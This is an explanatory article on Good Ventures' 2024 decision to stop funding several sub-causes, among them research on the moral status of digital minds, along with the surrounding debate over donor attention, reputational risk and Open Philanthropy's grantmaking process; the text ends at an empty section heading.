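# Good Ventures' 2024 Withdrawal from Digital Minds Funding and the Question of Donor Reputational Risk

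## How Good Ventures decided what to fund before June 2024

Good Ventures is the philanthropic foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, a software company. It supplies most of the money behind Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which researches causes and recommends grants to donors. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would withdraw from a handful of areas and would not fund research on whether AI systems could matter morally. For some years before that, the couple had left many decisions about what to fund to Open Philanthropy's staff, although the money was theirs and they had the final say.

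"Digital minds" are AI systems, and other computer-based systems, that might have experiences, interests or moral status. Much of the discussion concerns digital sentience, the capacity of such a system to have experiences that feel good or bad to it. A being is a moral patient, or has moral patienthood, if its interests count morally for their own sake. Someone who scratches a parked car may wrong its owner, but hardly anyone would think that the scratch wrongs the car. It is an open question whether some AI systems are, or could become, moral patients. AI safety research mostly concerns the harm that AI systems might do to people, while research on digital minds also concerns the harm that people might do to AI systems.

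Digital minds researchers try to find out which features go along with sentience and how far AI systems have them. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for projects on digital minds, puts such research at a tenth or less of what it should be. People can doubt that AI will be conscious and still see value in the research. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on AI systems that might have interests of their own, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who believes conscious AI is far away and might be impossible but still thinks it "unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether".

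According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, Tuna and Moskovitz founded Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and Tuna, as president, spent her first year asking a broad range of people for advice. The couple came to work closely with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had started in 2007. Their joint project began as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in 2017. In the GiveWell Labs years, GiveWell and Good Ventures assessed possible grants together, and Open Philanthropy said at the time that Good Ventures made the final decision. Alexander Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, recalled that getting a grant approved in the very early days meant emailing Tuna.

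### How a grant was made

By 2023 the procedure was longer and the donors were less involved in it. Open Philanthropy rarely asked for formal applications. An investigator, often the programme officer for the area, usually started with an hour-long call to a potential grantee, and the two then worked out the activities, the budget and the results they hoped for. Open Philanthropy said a typical investigation took one to three months and two to ten hours of the grantee's time, though a small or urgent grant could take a week and a complicated one nine months or more.

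An investigator who thought the case for a grant was strong wrote it up for the organisation's senior staff. They decided, often within two weeks, whether to give "conditional approval", which was in practice the decision to fund. The grants team then gathered the paperwork and sent a formal recommendation to the body that would pay, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which housed a fund for Open Philanthropy's grants. The payer did legal checks, gave its own formal approval and transferred the money. In 2023 the median time from the start of this last stage to payment was 25 days for American non-profits and 52 days for universities.

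Within Open Philanthropy, too, much depended on one person's judgement, that of the programme officer. Helen Toner described the organisation's "50/40/10" rule in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The remaining 10% could go to grants that met neither condition, subject to basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy. The organisation wanted to hire people who knew a field well and then trust them, since grants that many people must understand tend to be safe and conventional. Toner contrasted this with foundations where a board or a benefactor reviews proposals at periodic meetings, which can make it hard to predict what will be approved.

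Good Ventures could legally refuse any grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, but it almost always went along. Of more than 3,500 formally recommended grants, over 99.5% went ahead, and most of the exceptions were cancelled at the grantees' request. This figure covers only the proposals that staff chose to send, so it doesn't measure the donors' full influence. It excludes any ideas that investigators dropped early because the donors seemed unlikely to want them. It also excludes the larger decisions about which areas to enter and how much to spend on each, which Tuna and Moskovitz made with advice from staff. For instance, when Open Philanthropy reconsidered the balance between its two main portfolios at the end of 2022, it did so to make a recommendation to the couple.

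According to its *How do we decide what to fund?*, Good Ventures employed no full-time staff and relied on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for research. In 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, of which $155 million went to GiveWell's charities and related grants. It spent about $4 million, less than 1% of the total, on other areas of interest to the foundation. Good Ventures listed three board members: Tuna as president, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

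Open Philanthropy in turn depended on Tuna and Moskovitz, who funded most of its grantmaking and, as it acknowledged, covered its operating costs. Other donors also took its advice, but none on a comparable scale. A programme officer could therefore have wide discretion over a grant but no protection if the couple lost interest in the area.

### Earlier work on consciousness and moral patienthood

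Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, their neglectedness (how little attention others gave them) and their tractability (how much a funder could achieve). Judging importance meant asking how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, which required deciding who counts as a moral patient. Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* restated this test as how many moral patients an issue affects and how much a funder could benefit them. If the same sum could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people, a funder would need to know whether trout are moral patients at all and, if so, how much weight to give a trout's welfare relative to a person's.

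Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, took up only the first of these problems and considered only one possible basis for moral patienthood, phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). He published the results in June 2017. *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017) says they were meant to inform the organisation's long-term giving strategy. The full text is about 140,000 words long and unusually personal. Muehlhauser was not a specialist, drew heavily on his own intuitions, and warned that the conclusions did not necessarily reflect the organisation's views.

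Muehlhauser found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying, so he relied on rough signs that did not depend on any one theory. The four that seemed to influence him most were an animal's evolutionary distance from humans, the similarity of its brain to a human one, the sophistication of its behaviour and its number of neurons. He wrote down intuitive probabilities first and worked out afterwards what had influenced them, rather than calculating them with a formula. For consciousness of a kind he would care about morally, he gave 90% for chimpanzees, 80% for chickens, 70% for rainbow trout and 20% for Gazami crabs. He gave less than 5% to the only AI system on the list, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, as it was during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Muehlhauser called his numbers "made-up" and said it was unclear how anyone should act on them.

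For digital minds, Muehlhauser's more lasting contribution is probably his argument that a system could in principle behave exactly like a conscious being without being conscious. He imagined a brain in which one part passes information to a second, which processes it and passes the result to a third, which produces speech. The brain is then rewired so that the first part encrypts the information, the second computes on it without decrypting it (a known cryptographic technique), and the third decrypts the result. The person would still say the same things about their inner life, but would no longer have one if consciousness requires the second part to receive the information unencrypted. If this is possible, a machine's talk about its feelings is weak evidence that it has any. Muehlhauser did not know whether a system of realistic size could work this way, and he accepted that a reader who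 finds the idea implausible should treat some sophisticated behaviour as very strong evidence of consciousness. He also thought that people attribute minds far too readily, even to chatbots and simple geometric shapes.

Grants specifically for research on AI consciousness followed in 2021. Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records $210,552 in September for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. In November, the Montreal AI institute Mila received $237,931 for its part in the same collaboration, which also included the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* names Muehlhauser as the investigator and says the money would support postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. The two grants totalled $448,483, about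 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy recommended that year.

Work on animals received more. In March 2021 the research organisation Rethink Priorities got two grants totalling $315,500 for work on moral patienthood and moral weight, which Open Philanthropy hoped would help it compare causes, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*. In September 2022 Rethink Priorities got another $468,004 for research on the welfare and sentience of poorly understood species, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research*. The largest grant, about $981,000 in July 2023, supported Lars Chittka and Jonathan Birch's research on animal sentience, according to Longterm Wiki's *Queen Mary University of London — Animal Sentience Research*. The four grants total about $1.76 million, nearly four times the Montreal total, though grants with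 broader purposes may have paid for related work in either area.

Open Philanthropy filed the Montreal grants under risks from advanced AI and the other four under farm animal welfare. Good Ventures did not list digital minds among the major focus areas on its website. The field was at most a sub-cause within a larger programme, so the donors could drop it without closing any programme.

### Growth, and the loss of a second funder

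The organisation around these small grants was expanding fast. It recommended roughly $400 million in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022, by the count of Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, who also reported 38 new staff since the previous year's review. By March 2024, Berger put annual giving above $750 million and the staff at about 110, more than twice the number two years earlier. Open Philanthropy had added five programme areas over the same two years, which brought the total to twelve. The three that it launched in 2023 covered health research and development, public health policy and innovation policy. (Good Ventures' own figure of $575 million for 2023 is lower, probably because it counts only payments that the foundation made during the year, and other bodies paid for some of the grants.)

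The donor assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half over 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. By early 2024 the assets had recovered only half of that loss. In response, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of grants in global health and wellbeing, the larger of its two portfolios, so that a grant had to buy a year of healthy life for around $50.

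The other portfolio, global catastrophic risks, covered dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to be another major funder in this area. The fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent backer of effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It had set out to give away at least $100 million in 2022, partly to organisations that Open Philanthropy also supported. In late 2022, FTX collapsed and its fraud came to light. Open Philanthropy had never received money from FTX, but it had planned around the Future Fund and had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight" as Berger put it, that the fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars.

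Berger assessed the loss with a simple model in which the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the total money spent there, so halving the total doubles what the next dollar achieves. He estimated that the collapse had cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. On this reasoning, the remaining money should move towards the field. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find grants that met a higher standard than it had used before the collapse. It reduced its support for GiveWell's charities to $100 million a year, after allocating $350 million in 2022.

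In March 2024, the stated plan was to expand work on catastrophic risks, and staff complained that hiring was the constraint. When Open Philanthropy posted the opening of Berger's review on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a commenter asked why spending on AI safety was not far higher. Someone at the organisation replied that the main reason was a lack of staff. Another commenter disliked the dependence on "a single overwhelmingly dominant donor", a worry that the logarithmic model leaves out. In the model, the loss of a co-funder is a reason for the remaining funder to give more, but the loss also meant that grantees would find it much harder to replace funding that Good Ventures refused them.

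### The donors' closer involvement

FTX's collapse also changed how people inside Open Philanthropy viewed their past decisions, most clearly in the case of Wytham Abbey. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for this building in Oxford so that people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops and conferences there without hiring private venues. It agreed to the purchase when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the grant no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell the building.

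Berger did not consider this the real mistake, since a funder whose expected resources suddenly halve will always have made some grants that look poor afterwards. He regretted not speaking up. As co-chief executive at the time, he had thought it was not his place to try to stop the purchase because it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He had missed how easily critics could mock the building as an "effective altruist castle", and how the damage would reach people and organisations that had no part in buying it. He now wanted a higher bar for spending that could look "profligate or irresponsible" and harm the communities around Open Philanthropy.

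This was a form of reputational risk, the chance that a grant lowers the standing of the donor or of a movement linked to the donor. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, now counted it as a downside. But he also thought that such worries easily paralyse organisations, and he wanted to keep making large bets that might fail in embarrassing ways. His lesson was about spending that looks extravagant, and he did not extend it to research that merely sounds strange.

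In February 2024 Moskovitz published "Works in Progress", an essay on doing good, effective altruism and FTX, in which he discussed Bankman-Fried as an example of excessive confidence. He wrote that utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, often guided him, especially as a philanthropist. But uncertainty meant that it had little to offer in many situations, and in daily life he deferred to side constraints, which are limits a person respects even when crossing them seems to promise a better result. For example, he kept to the law without working out case by case whether breaking it would do more good. He wrote that "deontological duties necessarily shape how we walk the path", referring to duties that bind whatever the consequences. A donor with these views may accept an adviser's estimate of expected benefit without feeling bound to act on it,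 though it would be a stretch to read a funding policy into the essay, since Moskovitz found utilitarian reasoning most useful in philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's leadership changed during this period. Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 to work on AI safety, and in July Karnofsky (2023) confirmed in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that Berger would run the organisation alone. Berger (2024) then presented a largely new senior team in *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*, with Howie Lempel as interim head of the work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was also attracting more outside attention, as journalists asked whether it had too much influence over the debate on AI policy. It was the largest funder of EA groups, but Berger said he would like it to have a little more independence from a community and a brand that it could not control.

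In the annual review of 27 March 2024, Berger wrote that he now worked more closely with Tuna and Moskovitz than he had before becoming sole chief executive. Tuna in particular had recently shown more interest in engaging, and Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy and moral uncertainty. As a result, some decisions that staff would until recently have made on their own would "now reflect input from Cari and Dustin". Berger described this as a partial return to Open Philanthropy's early days, and noted that the organisation was not a foundation and did not ultimately control the couple's money. He expected them to remain deeply attentive to its advice and to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree. The review gave no concrete examples of the couple's influence on grantmaking, and a commenter on the EA Forum asked for some.

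## The June 2024 announcement and the areas it dropped

A large example came eleven weeks later, when Good Ventures published a short statement about its plans. Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, shared it on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024 with some notes from Open Philanthropy's perspective. Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas, but it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" (a sub-cause is one line of work within a focus area, such as farmed shrimp within farm animal welfare). By default it would also stay out of new causes in the near term. It explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas. It had already told the immediately affected grantees.

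### What the percentages cover

The exits came to less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and no whole programme closed. The statement gave no dollar amount or year. The 5% limit would be about $29 million based on the $575 million that Good Ventures paid out in 2023 on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, or roughly $37.5 million based on Berger's figure of more than $750 million a year.

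Both figures are upper limits, and the real sum may have been far smaller. If every focus area had lost nearly 10%, the total would have fallen by nearly 10%, so either most areas lost much less than that or some lost nothing. The exits also may not have saved money. When someone on the forum worried that animals were losing money to AI, another commenter replied that the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and that money from the strategies Good Ventures was leaving would go to others in the same programme.

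A grant that is a small share of the donors' budget can be most of the grantee's budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project got 80–90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to an answer to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a question posted on the EA Forum later in 2024. Percentages of the donors' budget also leave out any field that Good Ventures had never funded, because refusing to enter a field doesn't reduce existing grants.

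The policy on new causes conflicted with a plan that Berger had described in March, less than three months earlier. He had written that the global health and wellbeing team aimed to choose one new programme, perhaps on economic growth in poorer countries. The growth programme went ahead anyway. By early 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the organisation was about to announce who would run it, and it would have at least $30 million to give over three years. Another donor, the Livelihood Impact Fund, had agreed to help expand the programme, so Good Ventures may not have been paying for all of it. Still, "by default" seems to have meant that a strong enough case could justify an exception, though digital minds did not get one in 2024.

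### Who decided, and the higher bar

Good Ventures wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger confirmed this in the comments on his post, adding that Good Ventures had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. He apologised to the grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to foresee it.

Based on conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leadership, one anonymous commenter suspected that some of the leaders agreed with the donors' decision to leave these areas. The commenter also believed that staff had heard only that the work was over, not that it needed another funder. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was already open to working on such areas with new donors, and that his post had twice invited them to get in touch. The post does contain both invitations, although digital minds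 was the only excluded area he named in it. The suspicion about the leadership rests on second-hand reports, and nobody in the discussion offered stronger evidence.

Berger also announced a change that does not appear in Good Ventures' statement. Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for recommending grants "that could draw on limited Good Ventures bandwidth", meaning the donors' time, energy and attention. The higher bar applied within the areas Good Ventures was still funding, and Berger gave no percentage for its effect. A commenter predicted that staff, if asked, would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a judgement call.

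A higher bar of this kind is hard to observe from outside, because staff have to guess which proposals the donors would find troublesome, and a cautious investigator will drop the doubtful ones early. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, later argued that this was happening. Lightcone is the organisation behind LessWrong, a website at the centre of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism. In a podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that the risk to the donors' reputation now had to be obviously low, not just low. He thought staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. But if Habryka was even partly right, Good Ventures could keep approving more than 99.5% of the grants that reached it while the range of fundable work shrank.

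### Digital minds: an exit or an area never entered?

Berger described research on the moral patienthood of digital minds as a "new potential focus area" that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Other people counted it among the areas Good Ventures was leaving, and one commenter listed it with work on wild animals and invertebrates, which Good Ventures had been funding.

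When a funder leaves an area, grantees lose funding that they have or expect to renew, but the funder can give them notice or make a final grant. A funder that declines to enter an area may have nobody to notify. Researchers who had hoped to apply for money to study digital minds learned from a bullet point in a forum post that Good Ventures would not fund this work, and the 5% does not include the money they would have requested.

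The grants mostly fit Berger's description, though "new" is too strong, since Open Philanthropy had already recommended $448,483 for the Montreal project on AI consciousness. If Good Ventures had been spending that much on digital minds every year and had stopped, the cut would have been less than 2% of the lower ceiling of $29 million.

Grants with broader purposes could change this account slightly. In reply to the forum question about lost funding, someone from Rethink Priorities wrote that the organisation had probably lost significant funding for digital sentience because of the shift. The writer called this estimate speculative and did not say whether the money was a current grant or a hoped-for one. Open Philanthropy also warned that its public database, which nearly duplicates Good Ventures' own, generally left out grants that other donors made on its advice. The database is therefore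 an incomplete record of what its staff did for the field. On the evidence available, Good Ventures had paid for one project on digital minds and then declined to build a programme, rather than closing an existing one.

### Reconstructing the list

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas that lost support. Forum users began compiling one in the discussion of Berger's post, and grantees later filled in parts of it. The table below combines their accounts with what Berger, Moskovitz and Muehlhauser confirmed.

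| Area | Who attests it | How well attested |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed invertebrates, including shrimp and insects | Several grantees; Moskovitz discussed insect welfare as an example | Strongly |
| Wild animals | Rethink Priorities and Wild Animal Initiative | Strongly |
| Digital minds | Berger | Strongly, as an area that Good Ventures would not enter |
| Parts of the rationalist community | Habryka; Moskovitz largely confirmed it | Strongly for Lightcone, less so for other groups |
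| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Muehlhauser | Strongly that a limit existed; its extent and starting date are unclear |
| Community-building aimed at minors | The head of Leaf, an affected organisation | Well as an Open Philanthropy policy; its link to the June decision is unclear |
| Some macrostrategy and futurism | Open Philanthropy's update of October 2025, when Good Ventures became open to such work | By inference |
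| Gene editing | One commenter, who was unsure whether human uses counted | Weakly |

The evidence is best for the animal areas because it comes from several organisations that lost funding. Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that this funding had paid for much of its own work over the previous 18 months. Supporters of insect research had formed the Arthropoda Foundation to help scientists whom Open Philanthropy used to fund, but it had not yet replaced all of the money.

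The timing is more complicated for the rationalist community, because Open Philanthropy had begun to reduce its support for Lightcone well before June 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka recalled that, after about six months of delay, Open Philanthropy had refused to fund anything beyond LessWrong before he had finished explaining his plans.

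In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It said that its past funders largely could no longer support it, or expected to give less, for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". Lightcone had an interest in giving that explanation because it was raising money, but Moskovitz's comments make it credible. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if the work seemed to do good in expectation.

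Some entries have to stay uncertain because grantees could report that their funding had stopped without knowing who had made the decision. For example, the head of Leaf reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants focused on high-school students or other minors. That may have been one of the dropped sub-causes or a separate decision that Open Philanthropy made around the same time.

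### Right-of-centre AI policy

The most contested area is the political one. Later in 2024, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to support any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz, a large donor to the Democratic Party, who he believed did not want any association with the right. Habryka said he had pieced the claim together from what he had heard. He feared the restriction would polarise AI policy, because an organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy's money would have a reason to avoid Republicans.

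Another forum user said the claim was false but gave no evidence, and others looked for counterexamples. The answers to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* include three. Open Philanthropy had supported Civita, a Norwegian think tank that worked with conservative lawmakers on foreign aid. It had made three immigration policy grants to the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the American libertarian movement. In 2021 it had supported a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC.

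Habryka objected that Norwegian politics had nothing to do with a claim about the United States, which seems right. The Niskanen Center is arguably centrist now. The grant to the American Conservative Union is the clearest counterexample, but it is old, and it came from a criminal justice programme that Open Philanthropy turned into a separate organisation in late 2021. It shows that Open Philanthropy once funded a group on the American right, but is little help in judging what Good Ventures would accept in AI policy three years later.

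Habryka tried to check the claim by having o1-preview, an OpenAI language model, search a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. He concluded that there were no public counterexamples for that year. Another commenter pointed out that the grants might have no political leaning at all, and asked for the same search for left-wing grants. A lack of right-wing grants suggests a bias only if there are left-wing ones to compare them with. The model's answer classified animal advocacy and global health as left-leaning, and Habryka admitted that the answer was not good. He also accepted that less than a year of grants was too little to show much.

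Habryka narrowed the claim in the same period. When a commenter mentioned the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices, he agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund explicitly bipartisan work. But he still expected such a programme to lose its funding more easily over a link to the right than over a link to the left.

Around the end of 2024 Muehlhauser, who by then worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants, posted a list of what he considered misconceptions. He wrote that nearly all the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that he regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". A reader asked whether it was significant that he had not named Good Ventures among them. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that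 it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as fuzzy and very different from what Habryka had claimed, and he thought they might shift.

This is the best evidence on the subject. Muehlhauser was in a position to know, and the disclosure was awkward for his own organisation. It establishes a limit on AI policy advocacy but is not evidence of a ban on everything right of centre in every field. It is also vague. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and apparently got no answer, and "some time ago" could mean before or after the June announcement.

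Muehlhauser thought the limit should hardly affect what anyone did. His team had searched for right-of-centre projects for years and found few that met its standard, while other donors had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not come across most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices it and Good Ventures had made. Both could be right, because a funder that people believe is hostile will receive fewer good proposals and may then conclude that few exist.

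### The "blacklist" dispute

The term "sub-cause" fits farmed shrimp much better than it fits Lightcone, which could not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, and AI safety remained one of Good Ventures' priorities. In a comment on Berger's post, Habryka argued that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared its aims, rather than reducing its number of priorities. He based this on an email he had received and on what he had heard from others.

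A group might divide its time equally between AI safety and wild animal welfare. If a donor only stops funding wild animal welfare, the group can still ask for money for its AI work. If the donor refuses to fund anyone who works on wild animal welfare, the group loses the whole grant, however good its AI work is. It then has a reason to drop its wild animal work even if another donor would pay for it, and other groups have a reason never to start such work.

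Moskovitz agreed that Good Ventures was "reducing surface area". He explained that it had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but that he could not predict well enough from his impressions when a grant was made whether he would later regret it. He could not get to know every grantee, and he did not think he could escape responsibility for them. He therefore considered "broad strokes" necessary to drop enough of the areas that were causing trouble.

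This makes sense as a way of saving attention, because a donor who examines each case to exclude only the bad ones has saved none. But it means much of Habryka's description is accurate, since broad exclusions will also cover grantees the donor would not have objected to. Habryka called the explanation reasonable and said he would not describe the announcement as lying, but he maintained that Berger's post should have made the "blacklist nature" of the policy clearer. He was right about this, because a reader of the two announcements would have expected Good Ventures to drop subjects and would not have guessed that it was also dropping a community.

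It is harder to establish how widely the rule applied. Habryka later wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that a group working in an excluded area at all could generally get no funding, with occasional exceptions if that work was a small fraction of what it did. He named Lightcone, the educational programmes SPARC and ESPR, and groups in the Czech Republic that worked on AI safety and rationality as affected. But SPARC and ESPR teach teenagers, so the policy on minors could equally explain why they lost funding. Rethink Priorities, which worked on invertebrates, wild animals and digital sentience, reported losing money in those areas but mentioned no ban on the rest of its work. "Blacklist" seems a fair word for what happened to Lightcone, but there is little evidence that Good Ventures treated every excluded area this way, and much of it comes from Habryka.

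### The missing list

Soon after Berger's post appeared, commenters began asking for a list of the dropped areas. A small donor wanted to know where money had become scarce, and thought people planning to found organisations would need to know too. Another commenter called the omission glaring and warned that silence might draw more attention than an answer. A third sympathised with the donors but had come to feel that Open Philanthropy's public writing aimed to be defensible "while only saying true things". This commenter would have liked to know the hazards of each area, so that other donors could decide whether to accept them.

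Moskovitz replied that he would not discuss specific decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He described the attitude in EA communities as "give an inch, fight a mile" and chose to be "less legible instead". He clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists who wanted to debate the borders of the decision in the comments and in his private messages, not from hostile journalists, as some readers had assumed. He wrote that Good Ventures had not communicated more thoroughly on the forum because of its past experience communicating there.

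His prediction was reasonable, because people whose work fell just outside a list would have argued about each of its boundaries. Even without a list, Berger's post attracted more than 140 comments, and Moskovitz spent hours replying. At one point he wrote that speaking up had been a mistake, though he later apologised for his frustration.

But secrecy also made it harder for other donors to take over some of the opportunities Good Ventures was leaving, as it hoped they would. Months later, people were still asking grantees to describe their losses in public so that donors could find the gaps. The problem was smaller for digital minds, because Berger had named the field and asked for funders. People who cared about wild animals or shrimp had to rely on grantees and rumour. The lack of detail did not prevent attacks either. Habryka's sweeping claim about right-of-centre work circulated before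 Muehlhauser disclosed the narrower limit, which he did only after a reader noticed its omission from his post.

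## The reasons Dustin Moskovitz gave

Moskovitz would not list the areas he was leaving, but he discussed his motives in more than twenty replies under Berger's post. He gave his reasons piecemeal as he answered objections. Four recur: he and Tuna had limited attention, he lacked conviction about some of the areas, he felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and he worried about reputation and political influence, which was the only reason most readers noticed.

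Moskovitz later deleted his forum account. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), the page for Habryka's podcast episode, notes that the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, along with some by other people. Readers can still recognise most of his because people quoted him, addressed him by name or asked about grants that only he could answer for. He was defending a decision he had already made, so the comments are better evidence of how he understood it than of what caused it.

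### The "Terminator" remark

The central exchange began with doubts about the official explanation. Good Ventures had written that its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", and a commenter asked why research on digital minds would take up more of the donors' bandwidth than technical AI safety did. Good Ventures had also written that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" on, which raised the suspicion that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not believing in the other strategies.

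Habryka replied with two guesses. One was that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work was valuable, and that Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them. The other was that they had strong opinions about things that could harm their public reputation "or are generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs" on them.

Moskovitz rejected the guess about value. He called the guess about reputation and weirdness "basically right", but added that the harm fell on the effective altruism movement and its brand, not just on him and Tuna. As an example, he wrote that work on digital minds "primes the idea" that people concerned with AI safety are mainly afraid of machines becoming conscious, as in "Terminator scenarios", when this is only one of many ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

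In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. Most AI safety researchers worry instead about systems that competently pursue the wrong goals, which they could do without being conscious. But someone who hears that one donor funds both safety research and research on machine feelings may assume that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious. If they find the idea of conscious machines silly, they may dismiss the safety research too. The harm Moskovitz described would therefore be to AI safety, even if the research on digital minds was excellent.

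Many readers took the remark as an admission that reputation had driven the decision. Moskovitz then wrote that he had not meant to argue against work on digital minds, and that he saw digital minds as within the circle of moral concern. He had used the example only to show that his motives were not all "personal/selfish". He still thought the downsides he had in mind would be smaller if a different funder within effective altruism supported the work. He called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame", because energy, attention, stress and political influence also mattered and were more limited than money.

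One commenter thought Moskovitz had backtracked by attributing the decision first to reputation and then to capacity, and asked which mattered more. Moskovitz returned to the sentence of Habryka's that he had agreed with. He had read the words after "or" as extending the subject beyond reputation, and had been pleased to see this and chosen to engage with it. "The example in my comment is not about reputation," he wrote. Habryka's later comments seemed to Moskovitz only about PR, so he concluded that he had been wrong to agree. He edited his original comment to retract the agreement, explaining that what he thought he was affirming seemed to be "universally misunderstood by readers". Habryka replied that he had never meant only PR.

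Moskovitz's reading of the sentence is fair, since Habryka had named weirdness as well as reputation. Moskovitz's claim that the example was not about reputation is harder to accept, because he had introduced it as a cost to the movement's "brand". He may have been distinguishing between people thinking less of him and people misunderstanding AI safety, but most readers would call both reputational. The commenter who had accused him of backtracking accepted his explanation, but maintained that it had been "genuinely kind of hard to tell what you believe". Moskovitz withdrew his agreement with Habryka's wording, but never wrote that he had stopped worrying about the Terminator misreading.

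### Limited attention

The scarce attention belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna, not to Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz was also chief executive of Asana until 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Hiring more programme officers would not have given the couple more time, and it could have made the shortage worse by producing more grants for them to consider.

Moskovitz wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause area. He admitted that he had not foreseen the problem while Open Philanthropy was expanding. As the expansion continued, new areas increasingly had "some element of this problem", and he deferred "for a really long time, until it became too much". In another comment, he recalled that money had felt almost infinite in those years and that "we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too".

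Moskovitz seems to have taken part in few decisions at first. In a comment some time after FTX collapsed, he described the level of spending on catastrophic risks as one of the few decisions that he, Tuna and two others had always made together. A donor who joins in only a few large decisions can support a dozen programmes without much strain, but this gets harder when he starts to feel that he should have a view on what each programme pays for.

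His older comments also suggest what defending a single grant could involve for him, although he did not offer this case as an example. In OpenAI's early years, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million. Years later, forum users asked Moskovitz, rather than the staff who had investigated the grant, whether it had helped bring the company into existence and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. He looked through messages from 2016, discussed the history with Karnofsky, and repeatedly argued in his replies that OpenAI would have started anyway.

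### Conviction and "pain potential"

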